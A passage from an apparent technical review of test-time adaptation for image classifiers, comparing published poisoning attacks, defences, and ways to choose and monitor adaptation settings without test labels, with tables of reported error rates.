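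Another early attack violates the third. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who cannot see the model or its predictions but knows roughly what kind of data it was trained on. Ten malicious pictures lowered the accuracy of a network using Test-Time Training from 76.20% to 41.83%. This network adapts to one picture at a time and keeps its updates, so adapting to single inputs protects other users only if the service restores the original network after each one. Cong and colleagues tried four defences, including adversarial training, and found none effective.

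Su and colleagues object that these malicious images all arrive before the first benign one, which an attacker could rarely arrange. Rifat and colleagues add that the threat disappears if the operator resets the model often. Resetting does not help against attacks through the batch statistics, because these attacks take effect within a single batch.

### Malicious batches between benign ones

Su and colleagues then tested several attacks under their own conditions, at severity 5. They adapted the two earlier attacks to these conditions and added two new ones, one using malicious inputs with high-entropy predictions and the other using inputs with confident but wrong predictions. The table gives error rates on benign inputs. Like CoTTA, the adaptation method ROID averages network weights. ROID averages those of the current and original networks.

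| Benchmark | Method | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack, adapted | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | No adaptation | 43.81% | – | – |
| | TENT | 19.72% | 26.04% | 73.86% |
| | EATA | 18.03% | 18.94% | 45.20% |
| | SAR | 18.94% | 19.46% | 26.80% |
| | CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.72% | 18.34% |
| | ROID | 16.37% | 17.77% | 19.12% |
| ImageNet-C | No adaptation | 82.08% | – | – |
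| | TENT | 63.49% | 67.18% | 78.03% |
| | SAR | 61.26% | 62.91% | 72.58% |
| | CoTTA | 63.02% | 64.09% | 68.83% |
| | ROID | 53.42% | 56.97% | 59.89% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. This is true of the older attack, which adds less than 2 points to the error of every method except TENT on CIFAR-10-C, and largely true of CoTTA and ROID on that benchmark. But under the strongest attack, TENT makes far more mistakes than a network that never adapts. On ImageNet-C, every method still does better under attack than the unadapted network.

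The attackers in this benchmark know little, but they supply half of all inputs and can change each pixel value by up to 30% of its range, or about 77 on the 0–255 scale. Most other attacks described here that limit pixel changes allow only 8. When 10% of inputs were malicious, the stronger of the two new attacks raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 20.7% to 39.2% for TENT, from 18.0% to 22.2% for EATA and from 19.0% to 19.9% for SAR.

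Hiding the adapted model gave little protection, because an attacker can estimate it from the probabilities that the service returns. Against EATA, the attack with confident predictions caused an error of 45.2% with the estimate, 52.3% with the real model, and 23.3% with only the original network. Returning labels without probabilities might make the adapted model harder to estimate, but Su and colleagues did not test this.

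The results also depend on how the service forms its batches. Su and colleagues' general definition puts malicious and benign inputs in the same batch, but they describe experiments in which malicious batches are inserted between benign ones. In that arrangement, malicious inputs can't shift the statistics used to normalise benign inputs, so most of the harm has to come from parameter updates.

### Defences against harmful updates

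Su and colleagues added several safeguards to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C, again with half of the inputs malicious. One is an entropy threshold, much stricter than EATA's, that keeps only inputs whose top class has a probability of about 98% or more. Another trains the network to give the same prediction for a picture and an altered copy of it. Weight averaging makes the network change slowly, and random restoration resets about 1% of the weights to their original values at each step.

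| Safeguards | Error, confident malicious inputs | Error, high-entropy malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Entropy threshold | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Threshold and altered copies | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Threshold, altered copies and weight averaging | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| Random restoration only | 29.68% | 50.68% |
| All four | 20.41% | 20.30% |

The threshold does little against confident malicious inputs, as expected from the earlier results on filters. Altered copies make the largest difference against these inputs. Su and colleagues don't report each combination's error without an attack, but the best combination has about the same error under attack as TENT has without one (19.72%), so it is unlikely to lose much accuracy in normal use.

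These safeguards may work less well when devices share their adapted networks. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) used Su and colleagues' attacks in a federated system, where each device adapts its own copy of a network and a server regularly combines the copies. Five of the ten devices were malicious, and half of their inputs were poisoned. With TENT and simple averaging of the copies, accuracy on the benign devices fell from 81.19% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.13% to 55.15% on CIFAR-100-C.

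CoTTA lost more, falling from 81.61% to 74.82% on CIFAR-10-C. The attack doesn't explain all of this drop, which seems to contradict CoTTA's strong results above, because benign devices with CoTTA lost 3.3 points even when the devices shared nothing. Compared with those isolated devices, sharing under attack lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with CoTTA and 3.0 with TENT. Separate copies for each user therefore stop an attack from spreading only if the operator never combines them.

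### An attack without correct labels

Rifat and colleagues examined a different assumption, that the attacker knows the correct labels. The indiscriminate Distribution Invading Attack uses these labels, but even an insider who can read a batch sees only the network's predictions. When Rifat and colleagues repeated the attack with the predictions in place of the labels, it nearly failed.

They then designed an attack that needs no labels. Trained networks tend to give pictures of the same class similar internal features, and the malicious inputs move benign pictures away from the features typical of their class. The table gives TeBN's error when 40 of 200 inputs are malicious and the changes to them are almost invisible. The CIFAR results cover all severities, and the ImageNet-C results cover severity 3.

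| Benchmark | No attack | Older attack, guessed labels | Older attack, correct labels | Label-free attack | Label-free attack, original model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.98% | 21.04% | 34.11% | 38.87% | 36.03% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.44% | 52.21% | 64.21% | 64.03% | 60.22% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.78% | 46.29% | 51.54% | 51.06% | 49.03% |

Rifat and colleagues attribute the attack's failure with guessed labels to the number of wrong guesses, but that can't be the whole explanation. About 80% of the guesses are correct on CIFAR-10-C and 56% on ImageNet-C, yet the attack keeps a larger share of its effect on ImageNet-C. Another possibility is that the predictions easiest to change are often already wrong, so changing them adds no errors and sometimes corrects one.

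A defence that looks strong only because the attacker lacks labels isn't reliable. The label-free attack does about as much damage as the older attack with correct labels, and more on CIFAR-10-C. It still works when the attacker knows only the original network. Smaller numbers of malicious inputs also do considerable harm. On CIFAR-10-C, 10 out of 200 raise TeBN's error to 25.1%, and 20 raise it to 31.2%. The damage also depends on the network. On ImageNet-C, the attack added 7 points to TeBN's error with a 50-layer network but 17 points with MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones.

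This attacker still reads the other inputs in the batch, whereas Su and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot. The table compares the two studies on CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious inputs. For Su and colleagues, it shows results for the stronger of their two new attacks.

| Method | Su and colleagues, malicious batches between benign ones | Rifat and colleagues, malicious and benign inputs in the same batch |
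|---|---|---|
| TENT | 20.39% → 62.19% | 19.72% → 37.95% |
| EATA | 17.76% → 28.29% | 23.05% → 40.15% |
| SAR | 18.90% → 21.30% | 19.70% → 37.33% |

SAR loses little when the malicious inputs are in other batches but almost 18 points when they share a batch with benign ones. The tests use different networks, severities and limits on pixel changes, so the losses aren't directly comparable. But Su and colleagues allowed much larger pixel changes, which makes SAR's small loss in their test more striking. The difference is probably because SAR's safeguards protect the parameter updates but not the batch statistics. An operator who mixes users within a batch therefore can't rely on the results for separate batches.

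### Mixing weights under the label-free attack

Rifat and colleagues also tested the mixing defence against their attack on CIFAR-10-C. They call the mixing weight τ "momentum". The table gives error rates under attack.

| Method | τ = 0 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeBN | 38.87% | 37.70% | 36.21% | 34.22% |
| TENT | 37.95% | 35.26% | 34.48% | 33.56% |
| EATA | 40.15% | 35.33% | 35.36% | 35.33% |
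| SAR | 37.33% | 35.22% | 35.14% | 35.03% |
| SoTTA | 38.37% | 34.67% | 33.67% | 33.71% |

Even with 80% of the weight on training-time statistics, TeBN's error falls by less than 5 points, after the attack raised it by almost 19. Rifat and colleagues conclude that the defence depends heavily on choosing the right weight, which differs between adaptation methods. However, the differences in error between weights are small. SoTTA does best at 0.6, but by only 0.04 points, and EATA has practically the same error at all three non-zero weights. No weight in the table provides much protection, which is the larger problem.

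The table has no error rates without an attack, so it shows only the robustness side of the trade-off. Judging by Wu and colleagues' accuracy grid, which comes from a different network at severity 3, a weight of 0.6 would improve robustness slightly with almost no loss of accuracy.

The sweep also does not include a weight of 1, where TeBN becomes the unadapted network and the attack has no effect. In Wu and colleagues' grid, the unadapted network's error was about 12 points higher than TeBN's. A similar gap here would put its error at about 32%, lower than TeBN's error under attack at any weight in the table. An operator who expected this attack on every batch might therefore do better not to adapt.

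### An attack limited to marked inputs

Indiscriminate attacks cause many mistakes, which someone might notice. The attack by Nguyen and Nguyen instead changes predictions only for images that carry a chosen marker, such as a patch on a photographed object, and gives them all the same wrong label. The attacker knows the original network but not the adaptation method or other users' inputs.

When half of each batch was malicious, the attack succeeded in 67–93% of cases on CIFAR-100-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C, depending on the marker and the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, the success rate was 79–96% with the usual 32-layer network but 37–76% with a 50-layer one.

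The table gives attack success rates against several defences on CIFAR-10-C. The rates for no added defence, MedBN and marker removal are averages over five adaptation methods. Without an attack, about 3% of marked pictures receive the chosen label by chance.

| Defence | Marker across the whole picture | Marker in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 92.0% | 84.4% |
| EATA's input filter | 90.2% | 80.3% |
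| SAR's input filter | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| MedBN | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Removing the marker from pictures | – | 56.2% |
| CoTTA | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| CoTTA, adjusted attack | 41.4% | 41.6% |

The filters fail because the malicious inputs have even lower entropy than benign ones. CoTTA is by far the best defence, but a simple adjustment to the malicious inputs triples the attack's success rate without optimising against CoTTA. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute CoTTA's initial protection to weight averaging. That explanation is incomplete, because they also trace the attack to shared batch statistics, which weight averaging doesn't change. CoTTA's use of altered copies may also contribute, as it did in Su and colleagues' tests.

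An attacker would find it hard to control half of every batch on a busy service. The attack's average success rate fell to about 60% when the malicious share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when most batches had a share near 10%. A 38% success rate is still a serious risk if a single wrong label can cause harm.

### Monitoring predictions without labels

An operator has no correct labels during use, so monitoring has to rely on the network's predictions. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their attack to keep those predictions looking normal. They compared how often the network predicted each label with and without an attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.006 for their attack on CIFAR-10-C and above 0.03 for Rifat and colleagues' attack, which Nguyen and Nguyen had adapted to use markers.

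Such an attack is easier to detect when there are more classes and more marked inputs. Suppose 10 of 200 benign inputs carry the marker and all receive the attacker's label. With ten equally common classes, the label's expected share rises from 10% to 14.5%. Chance variation in a batch of this size has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so one batch would not be clear evidence, but 25 such batches would be if the mix of classes were steady. With 1,000 classes, ten identical labels would stand out in a single batch. Neither check would reveal an attacker who marks only one input.

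Other measures changed more, including how often a picture and an altered copy receive different labels. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack shifted this measure by 21.1, compared with 28.1 for the adapted version of Rifat and colleagues' attack and 18.1 for that of Su and colleagues. Nguyen and Nguyen treat the lower value as evidence of stealth, but they set no alarm threshold and don't compare the shift with the natural effect of a new corruption. They also don't test monitors that track changes over time or use the network's internal features. Their results show that normal label frequencies don't prove safety, but not that every form of monitoring would fail.

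### How the threat model changes the value of a defence

A short calculation relates these results to the cost of a defence. Suppose that a defence adds $c$ percentage points to the error when there is no attack, and that it reduces the error added by an attack by $D$ points. If a share $q$ of batches comes under attack, the defence lowers the average error only when

$$qD > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{D}$$

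The table applies this to indiscriminate attacks. The MedBN rows use Park and colleagues' results. The mixing row combines Rifat and colleagues' sweep with the accuracy loss from Wu and colleagues' grid, so it is only a rough estimate.

| Defence | Benchmark | Cost $c$ | Damage prevented $D$ | Share of batches that must be under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBN with TeBN | CIFAR-10-C | 0.27 | 8.95 | 3% |
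| MedBN with TeBN | ImageNet-C | 2.93 | 14.65 | 20% |
| Mixing weight of 0.8 with TeBN | CIFAR-10-C | 1.64 | 6.29 | 26% |
| MedBN with TENT | ImageNet-C | 7.30 | 12.11 | 60% |

When the attacker is weaker, MedBN has less damage to prevent but lowers accuracy on unattacked batches just as much. Park and colleagues' attacker knows the current model and the correct labels. In Rifat and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, an attacker who knew neither did about two thirds as much damage. If MedBN prevented the same proportion of that damage, the share of batches that must be attacked before MedBN is worth using would rise from 20% to about 30% with TeBN and from 60% to about 90% with TENT, and few services would expect attacks that often.

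A defence can also be less useful if an attacker is stronger than its designers assumed. Koziak and Guo tested MedBN on PACS with every picture attacked, and accuracy was 25.0% for TENT with MedBN and 27.8% for TENT alone. MedBN relies on a median, which can't help without a benign majority. Their own defence, SAFER, did much better in that test, but most of its benefit disappeared when the attacker optimised against it. Its drawbacks would still apply to every batch.

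Average error is the wrong measure for targeted attacks, which may change only one prediction in a batch. On ImageNet-C, MedBN stops nearly all targeted attacks on TeBN, but it causes about six additional ordinary mistakes in every batch of 200. If one batch in a hundred contains a targeted attack, the operator accepts about 600 more mistakes to prevent one that the attacker chose. That could be reasonable for a system that controls access to a building, but it would be hard to justify for one that sorts holiday photographs.

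## Choosing settings from unlabelled test data

Published figures for the accuracy loss $c$ caused by a defence come from benchmarks with correct labels. An operator has only unlabelled inputs, so can't measure the loss directly or tell which setting would minimise it.

### Settings chosen with test labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) note in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* that most adaptation papers list their final settings without explaining how they chose them. If researchers try 16 settings and report the one with the highest test accuracy, the score is the method's accuracy at its best setting. An operator without labels may pick a different setting and get lower accuracy. Choosing with test labels also favours methods with many settings to try, because each one offers another chance of a high score.

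Default settings don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Tempora* (2026) ran nine methods on ImageNet-C with their developers' default settings. If a developer had tuned those settings on ImageNet-C, the scores would still benefit from its labels. *Mobility Helps Learning* (2026) describes most existing methods as sensitive to their settings, so the problem remains current.

Cygert and colleagues measured how much accuracy remains when settings are chosen without test labels. They compared seven methods: TENT, EATA, SAR, MEMO, AdaContrast, RMT and LAME. AdaContrast and RMT learn partly by comparing altered copies of pictures. LAME corrects only the network's output and has no learning rate to tune. For most methods they tried eight combinations of learning rate and optimiser momentum, and for EATA and SAR they added eight that also varied the methods' own thresholds. Each batch contained 10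 pictures.

The test data were CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at severity 5, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-v2, and DomainNet-126. In DomainNet-126, a network trained on photographs labels clip art, sketches and paintings. The table lists the rules for choosing a setting.

| Rule | Setting it selects |
|---|---|
| Training-domain accuracy | Most accurate, after adaptation, on held-out labelled pictures like the training data |
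| Another benchmark | Most accurate on a different, labelled adaptation benchmark |
| Entropy | Lowest entropy on the test inputs |
| Consistency | Smallest change in predictions when the test pictures are blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered |
| Neighbourhood density | Test pictures form the densest groups in the network's features |
| 100 test labels | Most accurate on 100 randomly chosen test pictures |
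| All test labels | Most accurate on the whole test set |

The second rule follows Rusak and colleagues, who tune on ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions and reuse the settings elsewhere.

### Accuracy under each rule

The next table gives accuracy averaged over the five datasets. Without adaptation, the average is 44.2%.

| Method | Training-domain accuracy | Another benchmark | Entropy | Consistency | Neighbourhood density | 100 test labels | All test labels |
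|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 51.2% | 50.5% | 48.8% | 20.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| EATA | 47.3% | 46.2% | 13.5% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| SAR | 46.4% | 45.0% | 26.0% | 46.1% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| MEMO | 48.4% | 48.5% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 48.9% |
| RMT | 47.0% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 42.7% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| TENT | 46.7% | 48.0% | 16.4% | 47.1% | 42.8% | 47.5% | 48.3% |

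EATA gains 6.7 points over the unadapted network with its best settings, but only 3.1 points when the settings are chosen by accuracy on the training domain. When all test labels are available for choosing settings, EATA ranks second and TENT sixth, but TENT beats EATA under four of the five selection rules that use no test labels. An operator who picked EATA for its published score could therefore get lower accuracy than with TENT, which is older and simpler.

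LAME comes last under almost every rule, with an average of 32.4%, but this ranking means little because its ImageNet-v2 result probably reflects a failed run or a misprint. LAME's accuracy there was 1.07%, compared with 58.7% for the unadapted network. On four other datasets, its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the unadapted network's.

The entropy rule harms TENT, EATA and SAR most because these methods themselves minimise entropy. If the learning rate is too high, they can make the network confidently assign every image to one class. Entropy is then close to zero, so the rule selects that setting. AdaContrast has the same problem with the consistency rule.

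Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method's settings using a quantity the method doesn't optimise. They suggest consistency for the entropy methods, and neighbourhood density for AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO. Settings chosen this way usually came within a few points of the best setting. However, the team matched measures to methods using results from these same datasets, so the pairings need to be tested on new ones.

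MEMO's accuracy varies by less than 2 points across all the rules. It restores the original network after every picture, so damage from a poor setting can't accumulate. This reset also protects users from each other's inputs.

Cygert and colleagues conclude that selection rules worked consistently only when they used some supervision, either from a few labelled test inputs or from the pretraining data. Settings chosen with 100 test labels came within one percentage point of the best setting's accuracy in 20 of 30 combinations of method and dataset. Settings chosen on another benchmark did at least as well as those chosen with 100 labels in 17 of the 30, so the labels help mainly by preventing failures. For EATA on ImageNet-C, for example, the setting chosen on another benchmark gave 14.6% accuracy, below the unadapted network's 18.0%, while the setting chosen with 100 labels gave 32.3%.

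A hundred labels may not always be enough to choose a good setting. With batches of 64 on CIFAR-100-C, the setting chosen this way for EATA had 53.3% accuracy, when 67.7% was possible. So large a difference would rarely fail to show up in a sample of 100, so the 53.3% figure may also be an error.

The experiments tuned parameter updates and input filters, not the mixing weight τ or any other defence against malicious inputs. Some of the selection rules would probably work poorly for these defences. For example, choosing τ by training-domain accuracy would tend to give a high value whatever the corruption, because training-time statistics suit uncorrupted images, as Nandy and colleagues' results showed.

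### Choosing while the network changes

Cygert and colleagues ran each setting over the whole stream and then chose between the completed runs. A live service can't do this, because it has to return predictions before the stream ends. It could run 8 or 16 copies of the network in parallel and switch between them, but this would multiply the computation needed, and the best copy so far may not stay the best. In one test with SAR on ImageNet-R, the consistency rule first selected the best setting, then switched to one whose accuracy steadily declined, and returned to the best setting only after about 1,100 batches.

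In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute the difficulty to each batch changing the model used on the next. They found that choosing settings separately for each batch can reduce overall accuracy, even when the correct labels are available. For example, five update steps might give two more correct labels in the current batch than one step would. A rule based only on this batch would choose five steps, but the larger update stays in the network and may cause more than two extra mistakes later. The accuracy of a setting therefore depends on the whole sequence of earlier choices.

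Longer streams make the problem worse. Cygert and colleagues repeated the test data ten times, which left the corruptions unchanged but gave errors more time to build up. The table shows TENT's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C.

| Rule | Normal stream | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain accuracy | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| Another benchmark | 59.6% | 28.7% |
| Consistency | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Neighbourhood density | 40.8% | 1.9% |
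| All test labels | 60.2% | 60.4% |

Good settings still existed, and choosing by training-domain accuracy found them. Settings chosen on the other benchmark were no longer reliable, because a learning rate that is safe for a short stream can be too high for a long one. The recommended pairing of AdaContrast with neighbourhood density also failed on the longer ImageNet-R stream, reaching 7.4% accuracy when 36.8% was possible.

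The entropy rule was much less risky with larger batches. On CIFAR-100-C, the setting it chose for TENT had 5.3% accuracy with batches of 10 but 66.1% with batches of 128, only 1.5 points below the best. One reason may be that larger batches mean fewer updates over the same images, so the network has less time to collapse. Most of the attack studies used batches of 200, and the rule might do well for TENT at that size. However, it still failed for EATA with batches of 128 (44.5% against 68.2%).

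Similar problems seem to occur with medical data too. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that entropy and consistency fluctuate substantially under noise and domain changes, which makes results unstable across medical centres.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator could also try to estimate accuracy itself instead of ranking settings by an indirect signal. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) does this by running the adapted network ten more times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and counting how often the predicted label changes. If the network's probabilities are reliable, this disagreement rate $d$ approximates the error rate.

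A collapsed network breaks that link, because it may give the same wrong label every time. AETTA therefore raises the estimate when the predictions concentrate on a few classes:

$$\text{estimated error} = d \times \left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3}$$

Here $E$ is the entropy of the batch's average prediction, and $E_{\max}$ is its value when all classes are equally common. If 20% of predictions change and the classes are balanced, the estimated error is 20%. If $E$ is instead 80% of $E_{\max}$, the estimate rises to 39%.

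Lee and colleagues compared estimated and true accuracy for each batch of 64 images, at corruption severity 5 and with six adaptation methods. The table gives the average absolute difference, in percentage points, when the network adapts to one corruption after another. The confidence estimate is the average probability the network assigns to its predicted labels. The training-domain estimate is the adapted network's accuracy on held-out labelled data.

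| Benchmark | AETTA | Confidence | Training-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.0 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5.7 | 40.7 | 22.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 9.2 | 19.7 | 26.2 |

Part of AETTA's error is unavoidable because accuracy varies by chance between batches. If a network's accuracy is 80%, its accuracy on a batch of 64 typically differs from that by about 4 points. But moving τ from 0.6 to 0.8 changes accuracy by only 1 to 2 points in Wu and colleagues' grid for ordinary networks. An operator would have to average AETTA's estimates over many batches to detect such a difference, and averaging wouldn't remove a bias towards one setting.

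AETTA is better suited to detecting large failures. Lee and colleagues used it to restore the original network whenever estimated accuracy declined over ten batches or fell below a threshold such as 20%. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average. Accuracy rose by 37 points for TENT and 49 for EATA, which had collapsed, but fell by 5 to 6 points for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA.

Agreement between separate networks gives more precise estimates. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*. When they plotted many adapted networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on training-domain data, the points lay close to a straight line, after a transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ that stretches values near 0% and 100%:

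$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on training-domain data}) + b$$

The rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an operator can use it to find $a$ and $b$, then estimate a network's test accuracy from its training-domain accuracy. For example, with $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0$, a training-domain accuracy of 95% gives an estimated test accuracy of 89%.

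The table shows the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | TeBN | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 6.0 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

The estimates are almost precise enough to compare mixing weights on the CIFAR benchmarks, but not on ImageNet-C, where TeBN doesn't improve them. These figures aren't directly comparable with AETTA's, which are for single batches. The operator also needs several networks and labelled training-domain data, though 5% of the original data worked nearly as well as all of it.

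Kim and colleagues also chose TENT's settings by training-domain accuracy alone. The chosen settings averaged 0.4 points below the best setting on CIFAR-10-C and 4.0 points below on ImageNet-C. The gap reached 9.7 points for the learning rate on ImageNet-C, where networks with very low learning rates did not follow the line. On microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, the average gap was only 0.6 points, compared with 32.3 for the entropy rule.

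*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm that warns when an adapted network has become too inaccurate to use. The alarm uses 1,000 labelled training-domain inputs to set an uncertainty threshold above which a prediction counts as a likely mistake, and updates the threshold as the network changes. The error rate on test data is then at least the share of test inputs above the threshold, minus the share of training-domain inputs that are above it but classified correctly. If these shares are 50% and 8%, the error rate is at least 42%. The alarm also allows for sampling error, and sounds when the lower limit on the average error rate exceeds the original error rate by a chosen tolerance.

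With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm went off within 25 batches under the heaviest Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C and did not go off on uncorrupted images. It also detected a network that had collapsed to a single class. Its guarantee against false alarms holds only if uncertainty still predicts mistakes well enough on the new data, which an operator can't check without test labels. The alarm can show that a setting has failed badly, but not whether τ should be 0.6 or 0.8.

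Some researchers accept that a few labels are necessary. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) and *WISE-ATTA* (2026) have people label a small number of test inputs while the network is in use. Both use the labels to adapt the network, but an operator could also use them to choose settings.

### Setting the mixing weight from each batch

Other methods calculate τ for each batch, so the operator doesn't have to choose a single value for all corruptions. The simplest signal is batch size, which Schneider and colleagues' rule uses. *MixNorm* (2021) similarly updates its running statistics faster when batches are larger. Batch size doesn't indicate how severe the corruption is, so several later methods use the distance between the batch statistics and stored ones.

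Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023) give such a rule in *AR-TTA*. In terms of τ, and before smoothing over successive batches, it is

$$\tau_t = e^{-\gamma D_t}$$

The distance $D_t$ compares the current batch's statistics with those the layer used for the previous batch or, for the first batch, with the training-time statistics. It is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over channels, with each channel's activations modelled as a normal distribution. If the two sets of statistics are similar, $D_t$ is near zero and τ is near 1. As $D_t$ grows, the layer relies more on the current batch's statistics.

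The table shows why this is attractive. It gives accuracy with a batch size of 10 on two corruption benchmarks and two driving datasets, CLAD-C and the simulated SHIFT-C. The AR-TTA figures are for a version without the labelled training images that the full method uses.

| Dataset | No adaptation | TeBN | AR-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.1% | 26.9% | 30.0% |
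| CLAD-C | 81.3% | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| SHIFT-C | 93.5% | 85.1% | 92.4% |

TeBN helps on the corruptions but loses 8 to 10 points on the driving data, where successive pictures are similar and the original network already works well. AR-TTA avoids most of that loss and keeps the benefit on corruptions. It also updates the network's weights, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rule for τ. The rule has its own setting, γ, which someone still has to choose.

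*DomainAdaptor* (2023) also measures how far each picture is from the training-time and batch statistics, and gives the training-time statistics more weight when they are close to the batch. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* sets each layer's weight by comparing that layer's divergence with that of the other layers. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) makes predictions with several weights instead of choosing one, and combines the predictions according to their entropy.

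### How an attacker could influence the choice

Nobody appears to have tested an attack on these selection rules, so the risks below follow from how the rules work, not from experiments.

The distance rule has the same weakness as a moving average that speeds up when the statistics jump, because an attacked batch also looks unusual and so gets more weight. For the first batch in the hypothetical channel, $D$ is 1 under the benign corruption and about 8 under the attack, which has a variance of 16.8. With $\gamma = 0.5$, τ is 0.61 for the benign batch and 0.02 for the attacked one. The offset under attack is 1.98, compared with 1.39 if τ had stayed at 0.61. Smoothing would limit the effect of a single batch, but an attacked batch would still move τ in the wrong direction.

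Reversing the rule would protect against this attack but would also prevent adaptation to severe corruption. A benign corruption could produce the same mean and variance as the attack, in which case no rule based only on these two numbers could distinguish them.

An attacker could also cause harm that outlasts the attack. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) divides the divergence by the largest value so far and uses the result to set the momentum of its running statistics. One malicious batch with a divergence of 8 would permanently raise that maximum. A later corruption with a divergence of 1 would then have a scaled value of 0.125, instead of the 1 it might have been without the attack, and the method could fail to react to it.

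To change which setting the entropy rule chooses, an attacker needs malicious inputs whose entropy depends on the setting. Confident inputs with the same low entropy under every setting lower every score by similar amounts and may leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the benign inputs have a mean entropy of 0.6 at τ = 0 and 0.5 at τ = 0.6, so the rule would correctly choose 0.6. If a fifth of the batch is malicious, with an entropy of 0.1 at τ = 0 and 1.5 at τ = 0.6, the batch averages become 0.5 and 0.7. The rule then switches to τ = 0, which gives the attacker the most influence over the statistics. Finding such inputs would require knowledge of the network and the candidate settings.

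AETTA and the alarm could also miss an attack if the model classifies the malicious inputs confidently. If a fifth of the inputs are malicious and their labels never change under dropout, a 25% disagreement rate among benign inputs becomes 20% for the whole batch. Malicious inputs spread evenly over the classes would also avoid AETTA's correction for collapse. Confident predictions on malicious inputs would reduce the share of uncertain predictions that the alarm relies on. Neither method would reveal a targeted attack that changes one label in 200.

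Labelled training-domain data are harder to manipulate because the attacker doesn't supply them. But a network can be accurate on these data and still be vulnerable, because an attack through the batch statistics affects only the predictions for that batch. Labelling random test inputs lets an operator measure accuracy on the test data itself, but some of those inputs may be malicious. If 20 of 100 labelled pictures come from an attacker who has made them easy to classify only at τ = 0, they could outweigh a real difference of 1 or 2 percentage points in accuracy between settings. The operator could avoid this by labelling only inputs from trusted users.

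Experiments on related systems suggest that such manipulation is practical. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack on networks trained on both labelled and unlabelled data. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled data could make the network mislabel chosen test inputs, and the more accurate training methods were easier to attack. The paper's defence separated poisoned from clean examples by tracking them throughout training, but a service has no such history for a new batch.

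The closest parallel to a distance rule is a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and retrains on recent data. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes an attack that slowly adds useless traffic until this kind of detector misses more intrusions. It also cites a study in which another type of detector was insecure when the attacker controlled 5–15% of the traffic, a smaller share than in many of the attacks on test-time adaptation.

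## Choosing settings before deployment

An attacker who can only submit test inputs cannot influence settings that the operator fixed before deployment. At that stage the operator can also measure accuracy directly on labelled pictures, which are usually similar to the training data. The operator has no examples of the corruption that users' pictures will have, so the usual substitute is to corrupt the labelled pictures artificially and choose the settings that work best on them.

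### Tuning on held-out corruptions

Rusak and colleagues propose a standard way to choose settings before deployment. They tune on the four corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation), each at five severities, and keep the chosen settings for every other dataset. In their experiments they tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the test data and the loss that the network minimises. The number of passes matters because both entropy minimisation and their pseudo-label method collapsed after too many.

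The settings carried over well to ImageNet-R, where adaptation lowered a 50-layer network's error from 63.8% to 54.1%. Rusak and colleagues also assembled a harder test, ImageNet-D, with pictures in six styles. The table gives error rates before and after adaptation for the 50-layer network and for a much larger one trained with 300 million extra pictures.

| Style | 50-layer network | Larger network |
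|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40.1% → 37.3% | 29.2% → 27.9% |
| Paintings | 65.1% → 57.8% | 42.7% → 40.9% |
| Clip art | 76.0% → 63.6% | 45.0% → 37.9% |
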